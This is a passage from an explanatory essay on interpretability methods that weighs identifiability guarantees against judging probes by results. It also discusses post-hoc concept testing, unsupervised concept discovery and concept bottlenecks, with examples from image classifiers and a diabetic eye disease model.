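A pragmatic reply, which Joshi and colleagues attribute to Nanda and colleagues (2025), is that researchers should choose tasks on which success would bring them closer to their real goal, and judge methods by the results. On this view, a probe that catches harmful requests is useful whether or not its direction is a uniquely identifiable variable. Judging by results also avoids relying on internal measures such as reconstruction and explanation scores, which are weak evidence of usefulness.

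Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test task matters only if it carries over to the real one. For example, a probe meant to detect harmful requests might instead respond to words like "bomb". It would pass a test in which harmful requests contain such words but fail on harmful requests that avoid them. The test cannot distinguish this probe from one that detects harmfulness, which is what the real task requires. An identifiability theorem would state in advance what variation the data need, in this case harmful requests without those words and harmless ones with them. Joshi and colleagues cite probes on sparse autoencoder features that failed when the data changed.

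The answer is convincing for claims that go beyond the tested conditions. But a pragmatist can collect the missing examples and test the probe on them without a theorem. Such tests are needed even when there is a theorem, because methods with identifiability guarantees failed on real images in the light tunnel. Joshi and colleagues concede that practical success may be enough for exploration, and limit their demand to uses where failure would be dangerous.

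### What the other methods can do

The strongest advantage of methods applied after training is that they work on models people already use. Steerling-8B had to be trained with its concept layer from the start, and adding a concept to a bottleneck requires labelling the training data again. Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures per concept from a search engine to show that a standard image classifier associated dumbbells with arms. They also found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". Neither concept was among the network's labels.

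Unsupervised methods can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. Joshi and colleagues mention a study in which chess grandmasters improved by learning concepts that researchers had extracted from a chess program. Nobody could have listed those concepts as labels in advance. Label-based directions, as Wu and colleagues note, require someone to know the concept beforehand, although adding another one later takes little effort.

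The extra data can also come after training, as with the pairs of texts that sparse shift autoencoders use on a finished language model.

Taeb and colleagues raise the serious objection that when an expert finds an explanation added after training unreasonable, it is unclear whether the model or the explanation is at fault. Sometimes other evidence can settle this. Kim and colleagues examined a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4, and found that aneurysms strongly influenced its predictions of grade 1, although doctors associate them with a higher grade. The model also often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, which is consistent with that explanation. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give aneurysms less weight for grade 1. A concept bottleneck would have let her correct the aneurysm value for a single patient, but changing the weight given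 to aneurysms would have meant editing or retraining the task layer.
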